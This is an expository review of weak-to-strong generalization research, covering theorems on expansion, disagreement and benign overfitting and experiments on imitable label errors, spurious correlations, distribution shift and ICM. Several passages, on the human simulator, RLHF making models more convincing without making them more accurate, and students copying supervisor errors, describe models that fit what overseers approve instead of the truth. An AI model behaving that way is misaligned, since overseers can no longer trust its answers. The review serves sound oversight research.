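If the student disagrees with 20 of the 100 weak labels, its error is at most 0.20 + 0.20 × (1 − 1.2) = 0.16, lower than the supervisor's 0.20. Without the expansion condition, each disagreement might be a new mistake, so the bound would be 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40. The second term of the first bound is negative only if c exceeds two thirds, and any inconsistency between neighbours raises that bound. The bound also requires the supervisor to be wrong on less than half of each class.

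A companion theorem addresses coverage expansion. It assumes that unlabelled examples have both correctly and incorrectly labelled neighbours, in roughly the right proportions. If the student fits the weak labels well and answers neighbouring examples consistently, its answers carry over to the unlabelled examples.

Lang and colleagues measured expansion on IMDb film reviews, using a paraphrasing model to generate neighbours. On the negative reviews it covered, the rule was wrong 11% of the time. Measured expansion was 0.85, the bound on the student's error rate was 5%, and the worst of five training runs had an error rate of 4%. On positive reviews, the rule was wrong 33% of the time and expansion was only 0.50. The bound was 37%, higher than the rule's own error rate, so there was no reason to expect an improvement, and the worst student was wrong 35% of the time. On reviews the rule did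 not label, the worst students were wrong on 16% of negative reviews and 29% of positive ones, well below the error rate of random guessing. The test is encouraging, but it covers one dataset and one rule, and the expansion measurement is approximate because finding the worst-expanding group exactly is intractable.

The expansion condition comes from work on semi-supervised learning. In 1998, Blum and Mitchell analysed co-training, in which two classifiers see different parts of each example and teach each other. Lang and colleagues recover that result exactly as a special case of their own. Wei and colleagues used a similar condition in 2020 to analyse self-training. Applied to the film reviews, their bound requires weak labels on at least two thirds of the examples and a student that is consistent across whole neighbourhoods. Lang and colleagues remove the coverage requirement and need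 only a student that gives most examples the same label as most of their neighbours. They present their theorem as an extension of self-training theory, so the sceptic can fairly call it one. They also introduce the subject as a way to replace accurate but expensive labels with cheap ones.

Lang and colleagues argue that noisy-label theory doesn't describe weak-to-strong generalization, because no random process corrupts the labels. A weak model computes its label from the example, so if it mislabels "an incredible waste of two hours" once, it will do so every time. Lang and colleagues doubt that even instance-dependent noise describes these errors, since the chance of error on any particular example is either 0 or 1. Burns and colleagues do call the labels noisy, and both usages are defensible. But Lang and colleagues' argument explains why bounds that rely on random errors averaging out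 don't apply here. It is also a reason to see weak-to-strong generalization as closer to semi-supervised learning, where the teacher has always been another model.

### Disagreement as a measure of improvement

A different theorem connects the student's improvement to a single measurable quantity. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study models that predict a number, such as a quality score, and measure every difference by its average square. They assume that the student picks whichever function in its class comes closest to the weak labels. The class must contain the true function and be convex, which means that any weighted average of two functions in it is also in it. Linear functions on top of a frozen network form a convex class. Under these assumptions,

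student error ≤ weak error − disagreement between student and supervisor

If the weak supervisor's error is 0.20 and its disagreement with the student is 0.08, the student's error is at most 0.20 − 0.08 = 0.12. If the student imitates its supervisor perfectly, the disagreement is zero and the student's error is also 0.20, so there is no gain.

The proof is only a few lines long. In it, f is the true function, w is the supervisor, s is the trained student, and avg is the average over examples.

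1. The class contains both s and f, and it is convex, so it also contains every function on the straight line between them. A function a small step t along that line is s + t(f − s).
2. None of these functions can be closer to w than s is, because training chose s as the closest. So avg[(s + t(f − s) − w)²] is at least avg[(s − w)²].
3. Multiplying out the left side gives avg[(s − w)²] + 2t × avg[(f − s)(s − w)] + t² × avg[(f − s)²]. The last two terms together must therefore be zero or more. Dividing them by t and letting t shrink to zero shows that avg[(f − s)(s − w)] is zero or more.
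4. The weak error, avg[(f − w)²], equals avg[(f − s)²] + avg[(s − w)²] + 2 × avg[(f − s)(s − w)]. The last term can't be negative, so the weak error is at least the student's error plus the disagreement. Moving the disagreement to the other side gives the bound.

Geometrically, w, s and f are the corners of a triangle with an angle of at least 90 degrees at s, and the bound is a version of Pythagoras' theorem.

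Suppose two essays both deserve a 6. The supervisor scores every essay too high, and long essays higher still, so it gives the long one a 9 and the short one a 7. Its squared errors are 9 and 1, which average 5. The student represents essays only by their quality, so it has to give both the same score, and the closest it can get to the weak labels is an 8 for each. Its mean squared disagreement with the supervisor is then 1, and its own error is 4, which is the supervisor's error minus the disagreement. The student loses the bias towards long essays because it can't represent length, but it still scores both essays two points too high, because a student that can score essays at all can learn to add two points to every score. A student that could also represent length would reproduce the 9 and the 7.

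Disagreement counts in the student's favour here but against it in the bound from Lang and colleagues, because the two results cover different students. The student in this theorem already fits the weak labels as closely as its class allows, so it disagrees only where it couldn't copy them. Lang and colleagues also cover students that fit the labels less closely than they could, and for those students more disagreement can mean more mistakes. Neither result implies that pushing a student away from its supervisor would improve it.

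People can measure disagreement without correct labels, so if the theorem's assumptions hold, they could know that a student improved on them, and by at least how much, without being able to check its answers. But the assumptions matter, because the same amount of disagreement can indicate a gain or a loss in accuracy, depending on which model has the better representation. Charikar and colleagues also simulated a case where both models had very little data for learning their representations. The eight-layer network learned a worse representation than the two-layer network that supervised it, and the disagreement corresponded to a loss of accuracy.

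The exact bound also holds only with unlimited weak labels. For more realistic cases, Charikar and colleagues add error terms. If the student's class can only come within ε of the true function, one term is proportional to √ε. When ε is 0.01, that term is 0.1 before constants, which could cancel the entire 0.08 gain in the example above. The terms for limited data shrink with the fourth root of the number of weak labels, so halving these terms takes 16 times as many labels.

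In tests on predicting molecular properties, the gain tracked the disagreement fairly closely but not exactly. On Lipop, one of the three datasets, Charikar and colleagues trained a student on each of eight supervisors. Subtracting the disagreement from the weak error gave the lowest estimate for the student that was in fact best. But that estimate was 0.90, while the student's actual error was 1.07, and the estimates for the other seven were also too low. Choosing among students this way also requires knowing the weak error, which takes correct labels to measure.

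The original theorem doesn't cover classification, which most weak-to-strong experiments involve. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends it to a wide family of losses that includes cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. The paper also relaxes the requirement of a convex class. It lets the student be a weighted mixture of k models, which adds an error term that vanishes as k grows, but a single fine-tuned language model is not such a mixture.

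### Weak labels that are barely better than guessing

In all these results, the student improves because something prevents it from copying its supervisor. Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, show that such an obstacle isn't always necessary. Their student can represent the supervisor exactly and fits every weak label in its training set, yet it still generalizes better than the supervisor.

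Benign overfitting happens when a model has more features than training examples. The model can memorize every label, including wrong ones, through tiny adjustments along many unimportant directions. On a new example these adjustments mostly cancel out, leaving the signal that the labels share. Wu and Sahai model the features as random Gaussian variables and assume that the student's features emphasize the true direction more than the supervisor's do. As the problem grows, the supervisor's accuracy falls towards 50%, which is chance. The student's accuracy also falls to chance if it has too few weak labels, but approaches 100% if it has enough.

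A side result bears more directly on the charge that weak-to-strong generalization is merely label-efficient learning. Wu and Sahai train the supervisor on a small set of correct labels, then use it to label a much larger set of examples. They prove that in some cases the strong model does no better than guessing if it trains directly on the correct labels, but succeeds if it trains on the supervisor's weak labels. A method needs this advantage over direct training to have direct commercial value. The same theorem therefore explains both how a weak supervisor can succeed and how to get more out of a few expensive labels.

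It is unclear how far this extends to real models. In 2024, Somerstep and colleagues treated the problem as transfer learning, where a model applies what it learned elsewhere to a new task, and concluded that plain fine-tuning on weak labels tends not to work. Wu and Sahai contrast that result with their own, which describes conditions under which it does work. Those conditions include a helpful relationship between the two models' features, which nobody has verified for language models.

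### Where the student's knowledge comes from

Most of these theorems take the student's good representation for granted. Two papers from May 2026 try to explain what pretraining contributes.

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the task to finding one direction in a high-dimensional space. A random starting direction is almost at right angles to the correct one. If the concept is hard enough and the number of examples grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions, a student that starts from a random direction never finds the correct one, even with correct labels. Pretraining changes the starting direction. Yao and colleagues model pretraining as principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the data vary most, and they assume that this direction is close to the correct one.

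If the student starts close enough to the truth, training on weak labels brings it closer, until it stops improving at a distance that depends partly on the supervisor's bias. The proof's limit on the starting angle is between 0.6 and 6.1 degrees for the three examples that Yao and colleagues computed, though in simulations about 50 degrees could suffice. The theorem limits the student's distance from the truth but doesn't compare it directly with the supervisor's, so the claim that the student ends up closer than the supervisor relies partly on the simulations.

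Yao and colleagues also fine-tuned hundreds of checkpoints saved during the pretraining of two open language models, Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-7B. The supervisors had about a billion parameters, and the tasks were to judge which of two replies was more helpful or more harmless. Weak-to-strong generalization was essentially absent for roughly the first 15 Pythia checkpoints. Students then improved with further pretraining before levelling off. This pattern supports the elicitation account, at least for preference judgements that are common in web text.

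In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) assume the student has less precise knowledge. Its pretraining has narrowed each task to a small subspace but hasn't identified the exact direction within it. The student generates inputs that lie mostly in the relevant subspace, gets the supervisor's scores for them and learns from a transformed version of those scores. The number of scores it needs depends on the size of the subspace, not the whole space. In a simulation with 1,024 dimensions and a subspace of 128, many of the target task's units came close to the right direction within 10,000 steps. Ordinary fine-tuning hadn't achieved this after 20 million steps, and it had partly overwritten what the model had learned about a related task.

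The comparison is less favourable to weak labels than it sounds. Ordinary fine-tuning in this analysis uses inputs from the whole space, so much of the advantage may come from better-chosen inputs. Correct labels for the same inputs might work just as well, but Awano and Suzuki don't analyse that case. They also assume that the supervisor already has almost exactly the right direction, and their theorem doesn't show the student getting closer to it than the supervisor is. The student surpasses the supervisor in that it learns the task and keeps its other abilities, which is useful for a developer but is not a positive PGR on the task itself.

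### What happens with a very strong student

There is a general reason to expect weak-to-strong generalization to break down eventually. Burns and colleagues had already noted that plain training on unlimited data should lead to perfect imitation of the weak supervisor's labels. The argument is easiest to follow if the student is treated as a Bayesian learner that divides its belief among hypotheses and shifts it towards those that best predict the labels.

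Suppose the supervisor is wrong on 10% of examples, always in the same kind of case. Under the truth hypothesis, the labels are correct except for random errors 10% of the time. The imitation hypothesis describes exactly how the supervisor labels examples, so it predicts every label, including the wrong ones. Over 100 labels, the evidence favours the imitation hypothesis by a factor of more than a hundred trillion. That is enough to make imitation the more probable hypothesis for the student, even if the student initially assigned it a probability a trillion times lower than the truth hypothesis.

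A student only somewhat stronger than its supervisor is safer than this suggests. It may have no hypothesis that matches the supervisor, because simulating another system exactly can take far more capacity than the system itself has. If so, it can't predict the supervisor's errors and learns the intended task instead. As the gap widens, the student becomes able to predict the errors too. Imitation also gets easier if the pretraining data contain many of the supervisor's outputs.

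The model that Yao and colleagues use has the same danger. Supervisor and student have the same mathematical form, so the student that best fits the weak labels is a copy of the supervisor. In their long simulations, well-initialized students quickly overtook the supervisor, then slowly drifted back towards its level. Wu and Sahai's student avoids this danger even though it can represent the supervisor, but their result covers only cases with fewer weak labels than features. It therefore shows that a student can fit every weak label and still generalize, but leaves the case of unlimited labels open. In practice people can stop training early, and experiments have measured how much students overfit without early stopping.

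A more principled remedy would be virtual evidence, which lets a Bayesian learner use labels from a source it doesn't fully trust. Each label shifts the learner's odds by a limited factor, whereas a label treated as an established fact would make it discard every hypothesis that contradicts the label. Doubling odds of 1 to 3, for example, raises a probability from 25% to 40%.

Softer updates alone only delay the problem, since enough of them still add up to certainty. The total influence of the weak labels therefore needs a limit, with each new label counting for less than the last. If the first label can multiply the odds of imitation over the truth by 2, the next by √2, the next by the fourth root of 2 and so on, the labels together can never multiply those odds by more than 4. If the student initially treats imitation as a thousand times less likely than the truth, imitation will remain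 at least 250 times less likely, however many labels arrive.

This gives training a clear target instead of leaving it to chance whether the student fails to imitate the supervisor. It doesn't say how large the limit on a label's influence should be, and nobody has fully worked out how to measure that influence on a neural network. It also gives no further reason to expect superhuman performance or good answers on examples unlike those in training. If the weak labels have little influence, the student depends more on what it had already learned, and the supervisor is less able to correct it where that is wrong.

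### Assumptions that may fail for a superhuman student

The strongest link to semi-supervised theory is the assumption that similar examples have similar answers. It underlies the clumps in the spam example, graph smoothing and the expansion condition. The two literatures also both assume that the student's representation suits the task. This is the central condition in Robinson and colleagues, and Charikar and colleagues assume a version of it when they require the student's class to contain the truth. The idea that disagreement between models can reveal their accuracy also has a precedent in the theory of co-training, as Charikar and colleagues acknowledge. The newer theorems extend the theory to a student with a better representation than its teacher, but none of them depends on whether correct labels are impossible to get or just expensive.

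The assumption about representation is perhaps the least worrying one for a superhuman student, since a model that far outperforms people at a task presumably represents what the task requires. Imitation saliency is a bigger worry, because the model may also represent human errors very well. In the essay example, the student dropped the supervisor's bias towards length only because it could not express that bias. If a model can express most human biases, the theorem of Charikar and colleagues does not rule out that it will reproduce them.

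Yao and colleagues assume that pretraining gives the student a starting point near the truth. This is doubtful for a related reason. On a question that people routinely get wrong, pretraining on human text could just as well place the student near the common mistake.

Lang and colleagues assume that the supervisor is right on more than half of each class, which high overall accuracy doesn't ensure. Suppose people review 1,000 programs, of which 100 are unsafe. If their only mistakes are approving 60 of the unsafe programs, they are 94% accurate overall but wrong on most of the unsafe class, so the theorem doesn't apply to that class. The expansion assumption can also fail, because it requires the programs that people misjudge to have neighbours that they judge correctly. If people can't understand a type of flaw in any version, the student has no correctly labelled neighbours to learn from.

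People supervising such a model could still measure some of the quantities in these theorems, such as how often the student disagrees with them and how often it gives the same answer to different versions of a question. They could not measure their own error rate on each class or the expansion between correctly and incorrectly labelled examples, because both require knowing which labels are right. A student that had thoroughly learned a human misconception would also give consistent answers.

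## Experiments that change the kind of error in the weak labels

Most of the theorems guarantee an improvement only if something keeps the student from copying its supervisor's errors. Experimenters can test how much this matters by holding the supervisor's accuracy fixed and changing which examples it gets wrong.

### Why equal accuracy can teach different things

Suppose a weak supervisor labels 1,000 answers as right or wrong, and 700 of the labels are correct. In one version, the 300 incorrect labels fall on random answers. Among any 100 similar answers that are right, about 70 are labeled right and 30 wrong, and nothing distinguishes the 30 from the rest. A student looking for a general rule does best by calling all 100 right. Incorrect labels would outnumber correct ones in fewer than 1 in 10,000 such groups, so the student can judge nearly every answer correctly while agreeing with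 only 70% of its labels.

In another version, the supervisor gets every short prompt right and all 300 long prompts wrong. A student that learns the real rule matches 700 of the 1,000 labels, while one that reverses the rule on long prompts matches all of them. Training therefore favours the reversal, and the student ends up 70% accurate, like its supervisor. If the strong ceiling is 100%, PGR is close to 1 with the random errors and 0 with the long-prompt errors.

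Whether an error can be imitated also depends on the student. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) constructs two cases in which models predict a number and the supervisors' mean squared error is 5. The student's error is 3 when it can't represent the largest component of the supervisors' errors. When it can, its error is 6, which is higher than the supervisors'.

The effect of bad labels also depends on whether they fall on questions the student already gets wrong. *SIMIT* (2026), a paper on vision-language models that improve themselves, measures this overlap instead of relying on the error rate alone. Errors unrelated to the input leave the best solution unchanged even at substantial rates, but errors concentrated on the model's own failures reinforce them.

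### Artificial errors at the same accuracy

Burns and colleagues tested the two extremes on SciQ, the set of science questions. They trained linear classifiers (linear probes) on the internal features that a mid-sized model computes for each question. Each weak supervisor used only some of the features and the student used all of them, so the student could copy its supervisor exactly by ignoring the extra ones. The supervisors learned from 10,000 correctly labelled questions and labelled the other 13,000.

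The students barely improved on these supervisors, and agreed with them much more often than the supervisors were right. For comparison, the team took the correct labels and flipped random ones until the labels were only as accurate as the supervisors. Students trained on these labels became substantially more accurate than the labels.

A mixed version, which added random flips to the labels of a supervisor with 300 features, is more informative than either extreme. The student reached roughly the accuracy that the supervisor had before the flips, which suggests that training removed the random errors and kept the ones the student could imitate. A student can therefore be more accurate than its labels without correcting any of its supervisor's systematic mistakes. If a real supervisor's errors are partly random, some of the measured PGR may come from removing those random errors.

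The team then returned to the language tasks and built several sets of labels with the same error rate as a real weak model. They started from correct labels and flipped one of the following:

- random examples
- the longest prompts
- the shortest prompts
- the examples on which the strong ceiling model was least confident
- the examples on which the strong ceiling model was most confidently correct

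PGR varied widely between these sets, although they were all equally accurate. Students trained on labels with random flips often kept improving throughout training. Students trained on a real weak model's labels often improved for a while and then began to learn its errors. They learned the errors much faster when the flips were on the longest prompts. The confidence loss, which mixes the student's own predictions into the target, could still help when the errors were easy to imitate.

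In the harshest test, Burns and colleagues added a sentence to every prompt. It gave the weak supervisor's answer and asked the student for its own, so the student could copy the weak label just by repeating a word it had read. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with plain fine-tuning, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. The uncertainty on the 0.046 figure is 0.108, so that average is hard to tell from zero, though students did generalize on several individual tasks.

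The confidence loss probably failed here because it is phased in gradually. At first the student learns almost entirely from the weak labels, and in this test that period is long enough for it to learn to copy the sentence. Once its own predictions copy the weak labels, giving those predictions more weight only reinforces the copying.

This worst case is artificial because anyone could fix it by deleting the sentence. That fix isn't available if a model can infer on its own what its supervisor would say.

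### Overfitting and agreement

In the OpenAI experiments, students with much weaker supervisors often improved at first and then got worse well before the end of one epoch (a full pass through the training data). They were presumably learning patterns in their supervisors' errors. Overfitting normally means memorizing training examples, which usually takes several epochs, but these students were still seeing new examples when they got worse, so memorization alone can't explain the decline.

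Burns and colleagues measured the cost by stopping training at the moment when accuracy on correct labels peaked. This raised PGR by about 5 percentage points in reward modeling and 15 on the language tasks, compared with the end of training. (Both gains may be slightly too high, since picking the best of many noisy measurements favours lucky ones.)

Someone without correct labels could instead stop training when the student best matches a held-out set of weak labels. On the language tasks, this was about 10 points worse than stopping by correct labels. This happens because the held-out labels contain the same kinds of errors as the training labels, so a student that learns those errors appears to keep improving. The confidence loss reduced the problem. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, using correct labels to decide when to stop raised PGR by about 15 points with plain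 fine-tuning but only about 5 with the confidence loss.

Agreement between student and supervisor also measures copying. If a supervisor is right on 700 of 1,000 questions and the student agrees with it on 780, they must share at least 80 mistakes. With plain fine-tuning, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, on all three kinds of task and at all model sizes.

Yet larger students, as noted earlier, shared fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, even without early stopping. This doesn't by itself show that the supervisor is harder for them to imitate. In a yes-or-no task, a student agrees with a wrong label exactly when it gets the question wrong itself, so a larger student that can answer more questions correctly will share fewer mistakes either way. Some shared mistakes will also be on questions that are difficult for both models. A better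 measure of copying would compare the student with the strong ceiling model on the same questions, since that model was never trained on the weak labels.

### Imitation saliency

Imitation saliency is the main reason to doubt that the trend with size will continue. Large language models learn from text people wrote, including their arguments, reviews and mistakes. A future model may therefore have a clear internal concept of what a human reviewer would say about an answer, as well as one of whether the answer is right. The reviewer concept fits human labels better because it also predicts the reviewer's errors. Alignment theorists call a model that learns the reviewer concept a "human simulator".

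The students in the OpenAI experiments had no comparable preparation. Their pretraining didn't teach them to predict what a small model fine-tuned on science questions would get wrong.

Some evidence suggests that people's errors carry over to models. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, cite two findings from 2025. In one, fine-tuning on erroneous human supervision left language models worse than their base models. In the other, RLHF made models more convincing to people without making them more accurate. The second finding is what one would expect if reviewers tend to approve answers that sound convincing and the student learns that tendency.

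Canavan and colleagues ran a related test in which truth competes with a more salient feature. They gave the open model Llama 3.1 8B pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. They marked a random solution in each pair, for instance by adding exclamation marks or by stating in the prompt that some character agreed with it. They tested whether the methods could pick out the correct solution, either with no labels or after training on a much easier labelled task. Performance fell most for the most salient marks.

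A further test used political statements that could be sorted by factual accuracy or by political leaning, and the prompt specified which. Most methods picked up political leaning even when the prompt specified accuracy. None of these methods trains on weak labels, so the results don't measure weak-to-strong generalization directly, but they cast doubt on the hope that truth will be the easiest concept to elicit. Human opinion is usually right, so it might be harder to separate from truth than exclamation marks were.

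### Misleading backgrounds

Some newer experiments study errors that arise more naturally. Cows usually stand in pastures and camels in deserts, so a classifier can learn to recognize the background instead of the animal. This is a spurious correlation, a link that holds in the training data but doesn't determine the right answer. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) study what a student learns from a supervisor that relies on such a link. They vary the share of atypical examples, such as cows on sand, both in the supervisor's correctly labelled data and in the unlabelled data that the supervisor labels for the student.

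Their theorem covers models that predict a number. In the simplest case, the two models represent backgrounds in completely different ways, weak labels are plentiful, and half of the test data are atypical. Apart from a common factor,

supervisor error = p + (0.5 − a)² × m

student error = 1 + (b − a)² × m

Here a is the atypical share in the supervisor's training data and b is the atypical share in the student's. The number p is one plus the number of background features the supervisor uses, and m measures how different typical and atypical backgrounds are.

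With a = 0.4, p = 3 and m = 50, the supervisor's error is 3 + 0.01 × 50 = 3.5. If the student's data have the same mix (b = 0.4), the student's error is 1. If b is 0.1, the student's error is 1 + 0.09 × 50 = 5.5, which is worse than the supervisor's however many weak labels the student gets. The student can't represent the supervisor's background features, so it learns the supervisor's average behaviour over the unlabelled data. That average is most reliable for the mix of backgrounds that the supervisor learned from.

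Liu and colleagues checked the prediction on four image datasets, using supervisor-student pairs drawn from five pretrained networks. They froze the networks and trained only the final classifiers. When the supervisor had learned from balanced data, the student's gain over it grew as the unlabelled data became more balanced. When the supervisor had learned from skewed data, students still beat it on all four datasets if the unlabelled data were equally skewed, but the gain shrank as the unlabelled data became more balanced. A developer who balances the unlabelled images but keeps a supervisor trained on skewed data could therefore gain less from weak-to-strong training.

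They also propose a remedy: after the usual training, the student trains again on the examples where it is most confident, using generalized cross-entropy, the noisy-label loss that had not helped in the OpenAI experiments. Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 comparisons, and the mean relative improvement ranged from 4.3% to 11.7% across the four datasets. Accuracy fell by about 3 to 5 percentage points when the student retrained on all examples instead of the confident ones, and by about 0.5 to 3.5 points when it retrained with the ordinary loss.

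So a standard tool for noisy labels can help with patterned errors. But the theorem assumes that both models can represent the truth and that the supervisor errs because it has too few labels, which are also slightly noisy. Such a supervisor would stop making mistakes with enough data, so it is a poor model of people who share a lasting misconception.

### Unfamiliar data

A supervisor may also have to label examples unlike any it learned from, as when a radiologist reads scans from an unfamiliar machine. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, trained AlexNet on ordinary ImageNet photographs and had it label photographs with 19 kinds of distortion. For 11 of the 19, the student trained on those labels did worse than AlexNet.

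A repeat of the test used wildlife photographs from new camera locations, tissue images from new hospitals and satellite images from a different period. AlexNet averaged 45.6% accuracy and the student 46.8%, with an average PGR of only 1.8%. On the satellite images, the student scored 25.7%, below AlexNet's 26.2%, although training it on correct labels would have brought it to 59.7%. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, AlexNet scored 54.9% and the student 66.8%, against a ceiling of 74.5%, for a PGR of about 61%.

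The results on text were less stark. When a 1-billion-parameter Llama model supervised an 8-billion-parameter one on product reviews, PGR was 31% with familiar reviewers and 11% with unfamiliar ones. On preference data, a supervisor trained to judge helpfulness taught harmlessness almost as well as one trained on harmlessness itself, with PGRs of 22% and 23%. The student had more training examples in the unfamiliar versions of these experiments, so they may understate the damage.

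It is hard to say how much of this damage comes from the kind of error, because unfamiliar data can also make a supervisor wrong more often, and these experiments don't hold its accuracy fixed. Overconfidence may also contribute. *Trust Functions* cites earlier evidence that confidently wrong labels can completely destabilize a student's training under such shifts.

Jeon and colleagues respond by using several supervisors. The student starts with examples on which all of them agree, an idea that had already worked for noisy labels, and then learns how much weight to give each supervisor. With three supervisors, average PGR on the three image datasets was 16.1%, compared with 10.4% when the supervisors were weighted equally. The student usually gave most weight to the best supervisor, even though it never saw correct labels.

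In the main experiments, the supervisors differed only in their random starting points. The method also improved results when the supervisors differed in architecture or training data. But choosing among supervisors helps only where at least one of them is right. If they all give the same wrong answer, the initial training on examples where they agree will teach the student that answer.

### Systematic errors in medical labels

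*From Theory to Decision Rule* (Xu, James and Ryu, 2026) does hold the error rate fixed. It compares students trained on labels from BiomedCLIP, a model trained on biomedical images and text, with students trained on labels that have random errors at the same rate. The students are smaller than BiomedCLIP, so this is ordinary weak supervision rather than weak-to-strong generalization, but it tests the same point about errors. Scores are AUC, the ranking measure that EleutherAI also used, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

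On tissue images, students trained on BiomedCLIP's labels scored 0.09 to 0.11 lower than students trained on the randomly corrupted labels. On skin lesion images, they scored 0.08 to 0.20 lower. On chest X-rays with 15 possible labels, however, they scored 0.03 to 0.04 higher.

Xu and colleagues attribute the exception to the form of the errors. BiomedCLIP made only a coarse distinction between normal and abnormal X-rays, but this still gave some information about each disease because many of them occur together. Systematic errors can therefore preserve useful information that random flips destroy. They can also make labels misleading. BiomedCLIP's AUC for the label "No Finding" was 0.284, so it tended to rank the images in the wrong order.

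In their mathematical model, systematic errors leave a minimum error that more of the same labels can't remove.

### Human errors and noisy-label research

A student that beats a supervisor whose errors are random is doing ordinary denoising, as a spam filter does when some of its training labels are randomly wrong, so such gains support the sceptic's account. Burns and colleagues call it trivial to choose errors that lead to good generalization, and say that random noise is very unlike the human errors they ultimately care about. With human supervisors, the important errors are those the student can learn to imitate, because people share habits and misconceptions, and more labels from the same people will repeat the same errors.

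But noisy-label researchers also study errors that depend on the example, so imitable errors don't put the research outside the older fields. Most of the large literature on removing bias from training data deals with known biases, such as poor performance on a minority group that researchers can name, whereas people supervising a superhuman model would not know where their own judgements were wrong. Liu and colleagues' method comes closer to this situation because it doesn't require knowing which examples are atypical.

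A more distinctive problem arises when the student has already learned its supervisor's habits in pretraining. The test with the answer in the prompt is a crude version of this, and the results were very poor. Burns and colleagues suggest a more realistic experiment, in which third-grade children supervise the strongest current models. Researchers could still get correct labels for the questions the children answer, and the models' training text probably includes many of the mistakes children typically make.

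## Experiments that change how many correct labels there are

When a strong student model outperforms its weak supervisor, the weak labels may not be the reason. The student might have done as well with no labels, or with a few correct ones. Researchers have tested this by giving strong models anywhere from zero to thousands of correct labels, and by giving them correct labels only for easy examples.

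### Asking the strong model directly

The simplest alternative to training on weak labels is to prompt the strong model for the answer. In zero-shot prompting, the model gets an instruction and a question but no worked examples. For SciQ, Burns and colleagues gave the model a science question and an answer, and instructed it to respond with 1 if the answer was correct and 0 otherwise. Their five-shot prompts added five labelled examples.

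PGR doesn't account for this alternative, because it measures progress from the weak supervisor's accuracy. Suppose the supervisor gets 60% right, the student 70% and the strong ceiling model 80%, for a PGR of 0.5. If the student already got 72% right when simply asked, before training on the weak labels, then the training made it slightly worse, but PGR is still 0.5.

Something similar happened in chess. Zero-shot play improved with model size, and some students trained by much weaker supervisors played worse than the same models did zero-shot, so discarding the weak labels would have given better results.

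On the seven language tasks in the prompting comparison, zero-shot and five-shot accuracy was low for most model sizes but much higher for the largest. Burns and colleagues also tried prompts with five weak labels instead of correct ones. For the largest students, these prompts did about as well as plain fine-tuning on the full set of weak labels, and sometimes better, so the full set seems to have added little beyond what five labels provided. Prompts with correct labels still worked better than prompts with weak ones, and fine-tuning with the confidence loss generally beat prompting with weak labels.

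### Pretraining leakage

The sceptic can take these results to mean that the strong model could easily produce the answers with hardly any supervision. But that may be true only of tasks that human-written text already covers. Burns and colleagues think it highly likely that their models had seen questions similar to those in SciQ, perhaps on online forums. A forum where people answer science questions and correct one another is in effect a large set of rough labels. Even if none of the test questions appear there, a model trained to predict such text learns what a correct answer looks like.

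A superhuman model may instead get its abilities through trial and error. Suppose a model learns to design computer chips in a simulator until no engineer can judge its designs. Its training text contains engineers' judgments of simpler chips but no reliable verdicts on designs like these, so if someone asks whether a design is sound, the model might answer as an engineer would. Burns and colleagues call such abilities latent and expect them to be harder to elicit.

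Burns and colleagues conjecture that leakage may inflate the results of prompting even more than those of weak-to-strong training, because prompts probably work best on tasks that resemble what the model has read. They left this for later work to test. If they are right, five-shot prompts succeed partly because the benchmarks are familiar, and weak labels might still be needed for latent abilities. The AlexNet experiment gives this some support, since its students could not be prompted.

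### Labels that the model supplies itself

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, drop the weak supervisor altogether. (Collin Burns and Jan Leike, who had worked on the OpenAI experiments, are among the authors.) Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for labels that fit together according to the pretrained model, which then trains on them. It gives every possible set of labels a score:

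score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

To compute mutual predictability, the algorithm hides each label in turn, takes the probability the model gives it after seeing all the others, and adds up the logarithms of these probabilities. If the model gives each of four labels a probability of 0.9, the sum is about −0.4. If it gives each a probability of 0.5, the sum is about −2.8, which is worse. The weight α, initially 50, sets how much this sum counts relative to contradictions.

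Wen and colleagues penalize contradictions because a set in which every label is "true" would also be very predictable. They use only simple consistency rules, such as that A can't be better than B if B is better than A.

One of their illustrations has two pairs of opposite claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, or the reverse, and that hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code, or the reverse. The rules require one true claim in each pair, which leaves four possible sets of labels. Labels that favour both honesty and hacking would score low, because neither choice helps the model predict the other. Labels that favour honesty and correct code score best, because both choices match what the model has learned about harmlessness.

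Real datasets have far too many possible sets to score them all, so the algorithm builds one up gradually:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. It picks another example and gives it the label that the model finds most likely in view of the labels so far. It can also return to an example that already has a label.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, the algorithm tries the consistent combinations for that pair and keeps the one with the best score.
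4. It keeps the change if the total score rises. Otherwise it usually discards the change, and it becomes stricter about this as the search goes on.

Steps 2 to 4 then repeat, on average two to four times per label.

Training a model on its own labels is self-training by definition. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) groups ICM with repeated pseudo-labelling and debate between models, and explains all three as a search for behaviour to which the pretrained model assigns high joint probability. The paper calls the search unsupervised but the full training pipeline semi-supervised.

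Wen and colleagues tested ICM on Llama 3.1 models with four tasks: checking solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies (Alpaca), and guessing which of two blog posts a man had written. The table gives percentage accuracy after training on labels from three sources.

| Task | Correct labels, or human labels for Alpaca | Labels from GPT-4o | ICM |
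|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics solutions | 78.1 | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| Alpaca | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| Author's gender | 80.5 | 77.0 | 79.7 |

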